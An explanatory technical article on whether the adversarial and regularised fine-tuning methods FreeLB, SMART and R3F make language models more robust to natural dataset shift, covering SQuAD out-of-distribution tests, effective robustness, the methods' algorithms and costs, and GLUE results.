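# Do adversarial and regularised fine-tuning methods improve robustness to natural dataset shift?

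## Dataset shift and how robustness to it is measured

A language model is usually pre-trained on a very large body of unlabelled text and then fine-tuned on labelled examples of one task. FreeLB, SMART and R3F are fine-tuning methods that train a model to keep its output stable when its input changes slightly. They were published as ways to improve generalisation, meaning performance on examples that were not in the training data. Those examples may come from the same source as the training data or from a different one, and a method can improve performance in one case without improving it in the other. Natural dataset shift is a difference between training and test data that results from how people collected them, rather than from artificial changes to the examples.

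### From Wikipedia to product reviews

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, described pre-training and fine-tuning in a form that later work adopted. They pre-trained their model, BERT, on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, mainly by hiding 15% of the word pieces in a text and having the model predict them from the words on both sides. For fine-tuning, they started from the pre-trained parameters, added a small output layer, and updated every parameter on labelled data. Fine-tuning takes less computation than pre-training, and they could fine-tune BERT for question answering in about half an hour on a single Cloud TPU, one of Google's processors for machine learning.

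The labelled data in that case came from SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers to write questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and highlight the answers in the text, which gave 107,785 question-answer pairs. Every answer is a span, meaning one or more consecutive words in the passage. For instance, a paragraph on rain and snow comes with the question of what causes precipitation to fall, and the answer is "gravity". To fine-tune BERT on such pairs, Devlin and colleagues fed it the question and the passage together and trained it to score each word of the passage as a possible start and a possible end of the answer.

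Scoring needs some tolerance, since two people may highlight slightly different spans. The usual measure is F1, which compares the words of the predicted answer with the words of a reference answer. Precision is the share of predicted words that are in the reference, recall is the share of reference words that are in the prediction, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

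Suppose the reference is "within a cloud" and the model returns "a cloud". The SQuAD scoring script ignores punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", so the reference has two words and the prediction has one. Precision is 1, recall is 1/2, and F1 is 0.67. Exact match, a stricter measure, gives this answer zero. If several people have answered a question, the script uses the reference that best matches the prediction. The score for a test set is the average over its questions, normally on a scale of 0 to 100.

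Rajpurkar and colleagues split their articles at random, with 80% for training and 10% each for development and testing. No test article appears in training, but the test set is in-distribution (ID) because all the articles come from the same encyclopedia and were collected by the same procedure. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test set comes from another source. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) built three OOD test sets for SQuAD in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, using New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They matched the passages to SQuAD's in length and gave crowdworkers nearly the same instructions, interface and pay as the original project, so that little besides the text would differ. They then tested more than 100 existing SQuAD models on the new questions.

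The larger version of BERT scored 92.7 F1 on SQuAD's own test set and 80.8 on the Amazon reviews. The average drop across all models was 3.8 points on the newspaper articles, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. The researchers also answered about 1,000 questions from each set, after practising on 500 from the training data, and their average fell from 95.1 to 92.1 on Amazon. The reviews are therefore a little harder for people too, but their 3-point drop is much smaller than the models' average.

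More mundane explanations also fail to account for the drop. Miller and colleagues collected a fresh Wikipedia test set through the same pipeline, and the models lost only about 1.5 points on it, so the pipeline itself is not the cause. Removing malformed questions and answers from the Amazon set changed the average score by less than 0.1 points. If the new sources were harder only because they contain more answers of a difficult type, the models would have lost two or three points on Reddit, but they lost 14. The paper leaves open exactly what makes product reviews hard for a model trained on Wikipedia.

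In most other pairs of question answering datasets, the questions and the way people collected them change along with the text. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, used SQuAD as the ID set and 15 others as OOD, including sets based on the Amazon reviews, medical articles, school science textbooks, and *Jeopardy!* questions with passages from a web search. This is still natural dataset shift, and arguably closer to what happens when someone puts a model to a new use, but the size of a drop in score is harder to interpret. Miller and colleagues point out that human scores on SQuAD and on NewsQA, a set of questions about CNN articles, already differ by 10 F1 points.

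### Natural shift, synthetic shift and attack

Much research on robustness instead tests models on an existing test set that has been altered, for example by adding noise to photographs, blurring them or painting fog over them. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) reserves "natural" for test sets of unmodified images and calls the altered ones synthetic. Synthetic shift is convenient because an experimenter can define it exactly, vary its strength and apply it to any existing data. Nobody can define a natural shift, such as the difference between product reviews and encyclopedia articles, in the same way.

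An adversarial attack is a synthetic shift that depends on the model under test. For images, the attacker looks for the pixel change, within a tiny bound, that most damages that model's prediction. Jia and Liang's well-known 2017 attack on SQuAD models adds a distracting sentence to the end of a passage. A program writes up to five candidates, each resembling the correct answer without contradicting it, and crowdworkers discard any that are ungrammatical or do contradict it. The attacker tries each remaining sentence and keeps the one that gives the model its lowest score. Two models can therefore be tested on different sets, each chosen to exploit that model's weaknesses, whereas the Amazon questions are the same for every model.

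Miller and colleagues plotted each model's ordinary SQuAD score against its score on other test sets and fitted a straight line for each set. The line accounted for 89% of the variation between models on the Amazon reviews, a natural shift, and about 73% on the Jia and Liang attack, a synthetic one. A model's ID score therefore predicts its performance on product reviews better than its performance under attack. FreeLB, SMART and R3F all train against small perturbations, which are synthetic by construction, so the hypothesis that they also help with natural shift needs its own test. Taori and colleagues found little transfer from synthetic to natural robustness in image classification.

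Some shifts are hard to classify as natural or not. ImageNet-A consists of real, unaltered photographs, but only ones that one particular network had misclassified. Taori and colleagues count it as natural but analyse it separately, which seems right because the selection itself affects the results.

### Why the OOD score alone misleads

A method can raise a model's OOD score without making it more robust, because improving the model's accuracy on the task in general can also raise that score. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two models. The first has 80% accuracy on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, a drop of 5 points. The second has 90% and 76%, a drop of 14 points. The second model is one point ahead on shifted data because it is better at the task in general, so that lead doesn't show that it is more robust.

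The drop from ID to OOD performance also varies with ID performance, so using it instead of the OOD score does not solve the problem. In the study by Miller and colleagues, AllenNLP's version of BiDAF, an older SQuAD model, fell from 77.2 F1 on SQuAD to 56.2 on the Amazon reviews, a loss of 21.0 points against 11.9 for BERT. Across all the models in the study, each extra point on SQuAD was associated with about 1.36 extra points on Amazon. A fine-tuning method that adds a point on SQuAD should therefore add more than a point on the Amazon reviews and narrow the gap slightly, even if it has nothing to do with robustness.

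Robustness should be measured by comparing models with the same in-distribution (ID) performance. Such models can still differ under dataset shift. XLNet and a variant, XLNet-123, scored 95.1 and 94.9 on SQuAD but 81.7 and 85.7 on Amazon, a four-point gap that their ID scores don't explain.

### The baseline trend and two measures of robustness

To quantify the comparison, Taori and colleagues collected 78 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, without any special measure for robustness. They plotted each classifier's accuracy on the standard test set, acc₁, against its accuracy on the shifted one, acc₂. The points lie close to a line, the baseline trend, which gives the OOD accuracy β(x) expected of an ordinary model with ID accuracy x.

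They fitted the line on logit-scaled axes. The logit of an accuracy p is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Going from 50% to 52% accuracy removes one error in 25, while going from 96% to 98% removes every second error, and on a logit axis the second step is correspondingly longer. The practical reason for the choice is that the points lie straighter this way. (Miller and colleagues used the probit, a similar transformation built on the normal distribution, and on the Amazon reviews the share of variation that the line explains rose from 89% to 94%.) With slope a and intercept b, the trend is

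logit(β(x)) = a · logit(x) + b

The *effective robustness* of a model f is its distance above or below this line, converted back into percentage points of accuracy:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

An ordinary model has a ρ of about zero, however accurate it is. A positive ρ means the model does better on shifted data than other models with the same ID accuracy.

That is not enough to make a method worth using. A method could damage a model's ID accuracy badly and its OOD accuracy only slightly, and the model would end up above the line and worse on both test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second quantity, *relative robustness*, which compares a model f with the model f′ that results from applying the method to it:

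τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

τ is the gain or loss in performance on shifted data. A useful robustness method should make both τ and ρ positive. If only τ is positive, the method has improved performance on shifted data, but by no more than the trend predicts. If only ρ is positive, the method has not improved performance on shifted data, and the user would have been better off keeping the original model.

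An invented example shows how the two come apart. Let the trend be

logit(y) = 0.8 · logit(x) − 0.6

and take a model with 90% ID accuracy that lies on it. The odds of a correct answer are 9 to 1, so logit(0.90) = ln 9 = 2.197. The trend turns this into 0.8 × 2.197 − 0.6 = 1.158, which is the logit of 76.1%. Now a new fine-tuning method lifts ID accuracy to 92%. Then logit(0.92) = 2.442, the trend gives 1.354, and the expected OOD accuracy is 79.5%. If the new model lands there, it has gained 3.4 points on shifted data, and its effective robustness is zero. A paper that reported only the two OOD scores could present this as a gain in robustness. Any other way of getting from 90% to 92%, a larger model perhaps, would on this trend have brought the same 3.4 points.

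The table sets this method, A, beside three others, also invented, each applied to the same starting model.

| | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | OOD accuracy on the trend | ρ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90% | 76.1% | 76.1% | 0 | – |
| Method A | 92% | 79.5% | 79.5% | 0 | +3.4 |
| Method B | 92% | 81.0% | 79.5% | +1.5 | +4.9 |
| Method C | 88% | 75.0% | 73.0% | +2.0 | −1.1 |
| Method D | 92% | 78.0% | 79.5% | −1.5 | +1.9 |

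Only B is fully a robustness method. C has the highest effective robustness of the four but is not worth using. D is the most likely to be mistaken for a robustness method, because it raises both accuracies but leaves accuracy on shifted data below what the model's new ID accuracy would predict. The same line also distinguishes the two models of Taori and colleagues. At 80% ID accuracy it predicts 62.5% on shifted data, so the model with 75% is 12.5 points above the line, while the model that went from 90% to 76% is almost exactly on it.

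From here on, "effective robustness" always means the distance from the trend. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), a paper on image models, instead uses the term for OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy, and notes that this departs from the definition of Taori and colleagues. This ratio can rise when the distance from the trend does not, as with Method A, which raises the ratio from about 0.85 to about 0.86 while its ρ stays at zero.

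Effective robustness, a model's distance from the trend line, depends on which models are chosen as ordinary ones to fit the line. The fit is also uncertain, and Taori and colleagues estimated this uncertainty by refitting the line 1,000 times on random resamples of the models. The test scores are uncertain too. On the nearly 8,000 new Wikipedia questions, the 95% confidence interval for a model was about ±0.6 F1 on average, so an effective robustness of half a point is hard to distinguish from zero. There is also the question of why such trends arise, and they do not hold for some pairs of datasets. The method does work well when the new test set is simply harder than the original, because every model faces the same questions and the extra difficulty lowers the whole line.

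Awadalla and colleagues applied the procedure to question answering, using F1 instead of accuracy. They plotted each model's average F1 on the 15 other datasets against its F1 on SQuAD, and fitted the baseline trend to models trained with ordinary fine-tuning of all parameters. The methods they plotted include FreeLB and R3F.

FreeLB, SMART and R3F can each be tested by fine-tuning one copy of a pre-trained model with the method and another in the ordinary way, then comparing the two on data from a new source. τ is positive if the copy trained with the method scores higher than the other, and ρ is positive if it scores higher than its ID performance alone would predict. A method that improves only τ is a good way to fine-tune, but calling it a remedy for dataset shift would require evidence that ρ is positive too.

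## How FreeLB, SMART and R3F change fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning repeats one cycle. In a forward pass, the model processes a small batch of labelled examples, and a loss function measures the error, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. A backward pass then computes the gradient, which shows how the loss would change with each parameter, and the optimiser adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss. FreeLB, SMART and R3F keep this cycle but change the loss. All three make slightly shifted copies of each example. FreeLB trains the model to give the correct answer on those copies, while SMART and R3F train it to give the same output on a copy as on the original.

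### The worst case within a small bound

FreeLB and SMART build on adversarial training, a defence against attacks on image classifiers. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) formulated it as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, write this min-max objective for a language model as

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(X + δ), y) ]

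Here θ is the model's parameters, y is the correct label, E is the average over the training data and L is the loss. X contains the input's embeddings, one list of numbers for each word or word piece, and δ is a perturbation of the same shape. The norm ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries in δ, so a single limit ε applies to the whole text. The inner maximisation finds the perturbation within this limit that raises the loss most, and the outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to minimise that loss.

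Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it in several steps, which go uphill here because the aim is a higher loss:

δ_{t+1} = Π( δ_t + α · g(δ_t) / ‖g(δ_t)‖ )

The gradient g(δ_t) gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest from the current point. Dividing it by its length makes every step α long. The projection Π shrinks δ to length ε if it is longer than that and otherwise leaves it unchanged. With ε = 0.2, for example, Π multiplies a perturbation of length 0.25 by 0.8. After the last step, PGD training computes the parameter gradient at the perturbed point and updates the model as usual.

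This update may not lower the worst-case loss, because the worst-case point moves when the parameters change. The 2017 paper cites Danskin's theorem, which implies that, for continuously differentiable functions, the gradient at the true maximum gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so the theorem is more a motivation than a guarantee, but the worst-case loss fell steadily during training in the paper's experiments.

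An image is already a grid of numbers, so these steps apply to it directly. Text is harder because a word can't be changed by a small amount, and replacing one word can reverse the judgement, as when "the plot isn't bad" becomes "the plot isn't good". Zhu and colleagues point out that, even with a strong language model to suggest replacements, it remains unclear how to ensure the label still holds without asking people to check. A training program can instead shift the embeddings by any small amount in the direction of the gradient, on the assumption that so small a shift leaves the label unchanged.

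The shifted embeddings usually don't correspond to any actual text. This doesn't matter to Zhu and colleagues, who use the adversarial examples only for their effect on training. They call their embedding adversary strictly stronger than one that edits text, because it can reach points that no word occupies. That is true only within the limit ε, and replacing a word may move its embedding further than ε allows. FreeLB perturbs only the word embeddings and doesn't change the embeddings that encode each word's position and input segment.

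### FreeLB step by step

Each step of PGD takes a forward and a backward pass through the whole network, and PGD uses the result only to move δ. The same backward pass can deliver the gradient of the parameters at almost no extra cost. FreeLB, short for "free large-batch", collects these parameter gradients instead of discarding them. For each batch it proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a random starting perturbation δ_0, with every entry uniform between −ε/√N and ε/√N, where N is the number of entries. Set the running total of parameter gradients to zero.
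2. Run the model on X + δ_0 and compute the loss. One backward pass gives the gradient for the parameters and the gradient for δ.
3. Add 1/K of the parameter gradient to the running total.
4. Move δ by α in the direction that raises the loss, and project it back inside the limit if necessary.
5. Return to step 2 with the new δ, until the model has made K passes.
6. Update the parameters once, using the total.

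The model therefore trains on K versions of each example, X + δ_0 to X + δ_{K−1}. The last move produces a δ_K that the algorithm never uses. Zhu and colleagues interpret this training as ordinary training on a batch K times as large. They add in the notes to their released code, *Adversarial Training for Natural Language Understanding* (2020), that the extra examples lie at different distances from the original input.

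The FreeLB paper tuned K, α and ε separately for each task in GLUE, a set of nine language understanding tasks. On most of them, K was 2 or 3, α was between 0.025 and 0.15, and ε was between 0.15 and 0.6. For RTE, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, the values were K = 3, α = 0.03 and ε = 0.15. A random start with many entries has a length close to ε/√3, which is about 0.087 here. Two uphill steps of 0.03 in roughly the same direction increase the length to about 0.105. Most of the perturbation's length on RTE is therefore random, and FreeLB almost never trains on the unperturbed example. The uphill part probably still has most of the effect, since a random shift changes the loss far less than a worst-case shift of the same length.

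As a worked example, suppose a logistic model has weights (2, −1) and is given the input (1, 0.5) with the label +1. For simplicity, δ starts at zero and ε is large enough that it never limits δ. The score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, and the loss is ln(1 + e^(−score)), about 0.201. The loss rises fastest in the direction (−2, 1), which has length √5, so each step of length α = 0.1 adds (−0.089, 0.045) to the input and lowers the score by 0.1 × √5 = 0.224.

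| Perturbation | Input | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ_0 | (1, 0.5) | 1.500 | 0.201 |
| δ_1 | (0.911, 0.545) | 1.276 | 0.246 |
| δ_2 | (0.821, 0.589) | 1.053 | 0.299 |

FreeLB with K = 3 trains on the average of the three losses, 0.249. PGD with two uphill steps also needs three passes, but trains only on the last point, where the loss is 0.299. Ordinary training uses only the first point. With a learning rate of 1, the weights after one update are (2.18, −0.91) for ordinary training, (2.20, −0.88) for FreeLB and (2.21, −0.85) for PGD. FreeLB's update falls between the other two, so it is a milder form of adversarial training than PGD.

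### FreeAT, YOPO and the dropout mask

*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea of reusing the backward pass, in a method called FreeAT. After every backward pass, FreeAT updates both the parameters and the perturbation. It does this m times on each batch and starts the next batch with the last perturbation. To compensate, it makes m times fewer passes through the training data, so the total computation hardly changes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, training took 785 minutes with m = 8, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for seven-step PGD. FreeAT is still used as a baseline, for example in *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training.

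Zhu and colleagues object that FreeAT's updates to the weights and the perturbation are mismatched. In the worked case, FreeAT would change the weights from (2, −1) after the first pass, then train the new weights on δ_1, which is the worst direction for the old ones. The mismatch grows with the size of the updates. FreeLB avoids it by updating the parameters only after all K passes, which takes more computation than FreeAT. It is "free" only by comparison with PGD, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that the overhead over ordinary training is significant.

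YOPO, introduced in *You Only Propagate Once* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), is closer to FreeLB. Like FreeLB, it sums the parameter gradients from several passes and applies them in a single update. Between full passes, it also makes extra updates to the perturbation that take little compute. Because the perturbation enters the network at the first layer, YOPO freezes the gradient arriving from the later layers and recomputes only the first layer's part, n times for each full pass. On small image datasets, models trained with YOPO were about as robust as those trained with PGD, and training took a fifth to a quarter of the time. Zhang and colleagues describe FreeAT as essentially YOPO with n = 1, apart from the timing of the parameter update.

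If the first layer is linear, however, its part of the gradient is the same everywhere, so n small moves have the same effect as one large move. For language models, Zhu and colleagues treated everything up to the end of the first Transformer block as the "first layer" so that the extra moves could make a difference. The extra moves did not improve on FreeLB on any of the eight GLUE tasks tested. This is a reason to leave them out, although Zhu and colleagues did not search exhaustively for YOPO's best settings.

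FreeLB also changes how dropout is applied. Dropout is a standard technique that sets a random selection of the network's internal values, called the dropout mask, to zero in each training pass. If the mask changed in every pass, each uphill step would follow the gradient of a slightly different network, and δ_2 would not be a bad case for the network that trains on it. FreeLB therefore draws one mask per batch and keeps it for all K passes. In five runs on RTE, the median accuracy was 85.6% for ordinary fine-tuning, 87.1% for FreeLB with changing masks and 88.1% with a fixed mask. The order was the same on two other tasks. The runs varied by about a point, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but a good part of FreeLB's gain may depend on how it handles dropout.

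### SMART: a penalty on changes of output

SMART keeps the ordinary loss on unperturbed examples and adds a penalty for instability. Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, define the new loss as

F(θ) = L(θ) + λ · average over i of [ max over ‖x̃_i − x_i‖ ≤ ε of ℓ( f(x̃_i; θ), f(x_i; θ) ) ]

where x_i is the embedded input, x̃_i is a perturbed copy and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The function ℓ measures how far apart the two outputs are. For classification it is the symmetrised Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of predicted probabilities:

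ℓ(P, Q) = KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P), with KL(P‖Q) = Σ p_k · ln(p_k / q_k)

The KL divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P) generally differ, so ℓ is their sum, which does not depend on the order of P and Q. For tasks where the model predicts a number, ℓ is the squared difference. In the logistic example, the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.818 at the original input and 0.782 after one uphill step. Each KL term is about 0.004, so ℓ is about 0.008.

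SMART's penalty doesn't use the label y. FreeLB always pushes an example towards a wrong answer, while SMART penalises the largest change in output, even if that change makes the model more confident in the right answer. If the model misclassifies an example, the penalty encourages it to keep the same wrong answer under perturbation, and only the ordinary loss corrects the error. SMART therefore has separate terms for accuracy and stability, and λ sets the balance between them.

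SMART finds the perturbed copy by adding a little random noise to the embeddings and then taking an uphill step. Without the noise, the two inputs would be identical and ℓ would be at its minimum of zero, where the gradient is also zero and gives no direction. Jiang and colleagues used a single step of size 0.001 and a limit ε of 0.00001 on each embedding coordinate. Because the step size is a hundred times the limit, projection cuts the step back, and most coordinates with a sizeable gradient end up at the limit. A GitHub user pointed out that the released code scales the perturbation in a different order from the published algorithm, so there is some doubt about exactly what produced the published results.

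These perturbations are much smaller than FreeLB's. A text of 100 word pieces, each represented by 1,000 numbers, has 100,000 coordinates. Moving each coordinate by 0.00001 gives a perturbation with a length of about 0.003. FreeLB's limit on RTE was 0.15, about fifty times as large.

SMART's second part limits how much each update changes the model. Instead of simply minimising F, the new parameters solve

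θ_{t+1} = argmin over θ of [ F(θ) + μ · D(θ, θ_t) ]

The Bregman divergence D averages ℓ( f(x_i; θ), f(x_i; θ_t) ) over the examples, so it compares the new and previous models' outputs on the same unperturbed inputs. In optimisation, an extra term like this is known as a proximal term, and methods that keep each update close to the current model are known as trust-region methods. Jiang and colleagues expect the term to preserve knowledge from pre-training.

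In this basic form the term would do nothing at their settings. They took only one optimiser step for each new θ, starting from θ_t, and at that point D is at its minimum and has a gradient of zero. The version they used replaces θ_t with a running average of earlier parameters:

θ̃_t = (1 − β) · θ_t + β · θ̃_{t−1}

SMART sets β to 0.99 for the first tenth of training and 0.999 after that, so its moving average of the model's parameters covers roughly the last 100 updates at first and roughly the last 1,000 later. When the parameters change quickly, they move away from this average, and the proximal term pulls the model's outputs back towards those of the averaged model. The average starts at the pre-trained parameters, so the pull towards the pre-trained model is strongest early on and fades as fine-tuned parameters replace the pre-trained ones in the average.

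### R3F and R4F: random noise instead of the worst case

Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, simplified SMART by removing the search for a worst case. Their method, R3F, adds random noise z to the embeddings and penalises the resulting change of output:

F(θ) = L(θ) + λ · ℓ( g(f(x)), g(f(x + z)) )

Here f is the pre-trained network, which turns the input into an internal representation, and g is the classification layer on top of it. ℓ is the same symmetrised KL divergence as in SMART. Each entry of z comes from either a normal distribution with standard deviation σ or a uniform distribution between −σ and σ, with σ = 0.00001 in all the experiments. R3F has no uphill steps and no proximal term. Its stated purpose is to prevent fine-tuning from degrading the pre-trained representations, which the paper's title calls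 "representational collapse".

Random noise is a much weaker test of stability than a worst-case search. A small perturbation changes the output in proportion to its component along the most sensitive direction. If the perturbation is random, the square of that component is on average 1/d of the squared length in d dimensions. The symmetrised KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change in the output. In a simple model with a single score, like the logistic example but with 100,000 inputs, random noise would therefore produce a penalty about 100,000 times smaller than a worst-case perturbation of the same length. A real network has several outputs and more than one sensitive direction, but the gap will still be very large. R3F did not offset it with a larger penalty weight, since on GLUE λ never exceeded 5, the same maximum as in SMART. It is therefore puzzling that R3F performed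 about as well as SMART in Aghajanyan and colleagues' experiments.

R4F is R3F with an additional constraint on g, called spectral normalisation. It divides each weight matrix in the classification layer by its largest singular value, which is the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch any input. The layer's scores then cannot change by more than the representation does. In text generation, g has no weights of its own, so only R3F applies. The name RXF covers both methods.

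The justification for R4F is weaker than that for R3F. Aghajanyan and colleagues argue that constraining g in this way guarantees that a small change in the output means a small change in the representation. But spectral normalisation does the reverse, limiting how much the output can change when the representation changes. A classification layer that reduces perhaps a thousand numbers to two or three scores ignores most directions, so the representation can move in those directions without changing the output. The proof in their appendix also relies on the determinant of W, which exists only if W is square. R4F may still work in practice, but this argument doesn't establish why.

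### Dropout noise in the R3F penalty

The released code suggests that dropout may contribute to R3F's performance. R3F compares two forward passes, one with noise z and one without. If each pass has its own dropout mask, the outputs differ even when z is zero, so the penalty also measures the effect of dropout.

The model-sharing site Hugging Face has a copy of the R3F code that Facebook released for fairseq, its toolkit for training language models. For sentence classification, the code runs the model on the clean embeddings, then on a copy with added noise. Both passes run in training mode, and the R3F code neither resets the random seed nor passes on a dropout mask. The summarisation version does the same, as does the separate implementation in PyText, another Facebook toolkit. The example command in the R3F instructions, also copied on Hugging Face, sets dropout to 0.1, so the two passes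 use different dropout masks, whereas FreeLB keeps the mask fixed.

Dropout probably accounts for most of the penalty, since it removes a tenth of the values at many points in the network, while the noise changes each embedding coordinate by at most 0.00001. Rounding may weaken the noise further. The example command trains with 16-bit numbers, which are about 0.00003 apart near 0.05, so adding 0.00001 to one of them and rounding gives the original number. By this arithmetic, the noise has no effect on any coordinate above about 0.03 in absolute value.

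If so, R3F as released largely trains the model to give consistent outputs under dropout. Other researchers have since used the difference between two dropout passes as a penalty by itself, so this could well improve generalisation. It would also explain how R3F could match SMART with small, non-adversarial noise. Running R3F with σ = 0, or with the same dropout mask for both passes, would test this directly, but Aghajanyan and colleagues report neither experiment. R3F's results are therefore weak evidence about the effect of embedding noise itself.

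### What the methods cost

Aghajanyan and colleagues compared the computation needed for one parameter update, counting a backward pass as two forward passes. S is the number of gradient ascent steps.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total, in forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| R3F and R4F | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| FreeLB | 1 + S | 1 + S | 3 + 3S |
| SMART | 1 + S | 1 + S | 3 + 3S |

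FreeLB makes K passes and trains on the points before the last move, so K corresponds to 1 + S. With the usual K of 2 or 3, it uses 6 or 9 units of compute, two or three times as much as ordinary fine-tuning.

The table's figure for R3F looks too low. The released code calls the backward pass only once, but the penalty depends on the outputs of both forward passes, so that call has to go back through both. This takes about twice the work of an ordinary backward pass and brings the total to about 6 units, the same as FreeLB with K = 2. The figure for SMART also seems low. The table gives two forward passes, but with one uphill step the published algorithm needs four: one on the clean input, one on the noisy copy to find the uphill direction, one on the final perturbed copy, and one through the averaged model for the proximal term.

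R3F still needs less computation than SMART by this count, and its advantage over FreeLB depends on K. Aghajanyan and colleagues also timed ten runs per method on SST-2, a task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and present the result as evidence that R3F is faster. They measured the time each run took to reach its best version of the model, which depends on how many updates the run needed and how long each update took.

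### How much FreeLB stabilises the loss

Zhu and colleagues measured directly whether FreeLB makes a model more stable under embedding perturbations. For an input X, they computed the largest increase in loss within the limit:

ΔL_max(X, ε) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(X + δ), y) − L(f_θ(X), y)

The search for this maximum used 2,000 steps of PGD, far more than the two or three that FreeLB uses in training. When repeated from 100 random starts, the search reached almost the same value each time, so that value is probably close to the true maximum. The inputs were only the held-out development examples that every model in the comparison classified correctly.

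Zhu and colleagues set the limit ε separately for each example, lowering it until a reference model classified everything within the limit correctly. This favours the reference model, so they ran the procedure twice, once with the FreeLB model as reference and once with the PGD model. The table gives the median increase in loss for RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, with FreeLB as the reference.

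| Task | Examples | Ordinary fine-tuning | PGD | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 227 | 0.00051 | 0.00047 | 0.00030 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 850 | 0.00061 | 0.01282 | 0.00014 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 355 | 0.0102 | 0.0057 | 0.0036 |

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, FreeLB reduced the median increase in loss under perturbation by 41% on RTE, 77% on CoLA and 65% on MRPC. FreeLB's median was also lower than PGD's on all three tasks. PGD's median was large on CoLA, but the PGD model's loss on the same examples was already far higher than the other models' before any perturbation.

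The spread around these medians is wide. On RTE, the standard deviation was about 0.16 for FreeLB, compared with about 1.5 for ordinary fine-tuning. FreeLB's figure was still more than 500 times its median, so a small number of examples must have had very large increases. When the PGD model set the limits, FreeLB's standard deviation on RTE rose to 1.1, against 0.18 for PGD, although FreeLB's median was still lower. FreeLB clearly stabilises the loss around most inputs, but the evidence is mixed on whether it does so for the most fragile ones.

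The search uses the same kind of perturbation that FreeLB trains against, so it tests robustness to a synthetic shift. Zhu and colleagues suggest that stability under these perturbations improves generalisation, and their models' scores on RTE and CoLA fit that view. On MRPC, the FreeLB model's median increase in loss was about a third of the ordinary model's, but its development score was slightly lower, 91.2% against 91.7%.

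## The case that these methods help on new data

### Smoothness and overfitting

Jiang and colleagues designed SMART to reduce overfitting, which occurs when a model learns details of its training examples that don't hold for others. A pre-trained model has hundreds of millions of parameters, but many tasks have only a few thousand labelled examples. Ordinary fine-tuning can therefore fit the training data by bending the boundary between classes around individual examples. The smoothness penalty discourages such bends by penalising changes in the model's output under small perturbations. The boundary then stays further from the training examples, and the model is more likely to give the same answer for a new example that resembles one of them.

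Zhu and colleagues make a similar argument for FreeLB. They cite a theoretical result that a method's generalisation error can be up to √T times smaller if its output stays the same under T transformations of the input. FreeLB trains on K versions of each example, so with K = 3 the factor is at most about 1.7. They also point out that adversarial training often lowers computer vision models' accuracy on unaltered images, by as much as 15% on ImageNet, but tends to raise the accuracy of language models.

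Both arguments are about new examples from the same source. Jiang and colleagues use "out-of-domain" for the pre-training text and "target domain" for the fine-tuning task. Their argument extends to dataset shift only if the details that a model overfits are specific to one source. For example, a sentiment classifier might learn to associate a certain actor's name with good reviews. This shortcut will cause some errors on other film reviews and is useless on reviews of kettles. Smoothness doesn't necessarily remove the shortcut, because a model can rely on a name and still give a stable output when the name's embedding changes slightly.

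### Results on GLUE

On the GLUE test sets, FreeLB raised the overall score of BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, from 78.3 to 79.4. It raised the score of RoBERTa-large from 88.5 to 88.8, but both RoBERTa scores come from ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models. Zhu and colleagues used seven models per task for FreeLB. On the development sets, FreeLB also improved single RoBERTa models by 0.3 to 3.1 points on eight tasks.

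The gains broadly fit the overfitting argument. BERT-base gained 3.7 points on RTE, which has 2,500 training examples, and 2.4 on CoLA, which has 8,500, but only 0.1 on SST-2, which has 67,000. MRPC is an exception, since its F1 score fell by 0.8 even though it has just 3,700 examples.

Jiang and colleagues tested the argument more directly by removing one part of SMART at a time. They used BERT-base on tasks including MNLI, where the model classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

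| Version | MNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.5% | 63.5% |
| SMART | 85.6% | 71.2% |
| SMART without the proximal term | 85.4% | 71.2% |
| SMART without the smoothness penalty | 84.8% | 70.8% |

Removing the smoothness penalty eliminates most of the gain on MNLI, as the argument implies, but very little of the much larger gain on RTE. The RTE development set has only 277 examples, so the 0.4-point difference is one example. Either each part of SMART can produce nearly all of the RTE gain by itself, or much of the gain comes from something else the versions share, such as the training settings.

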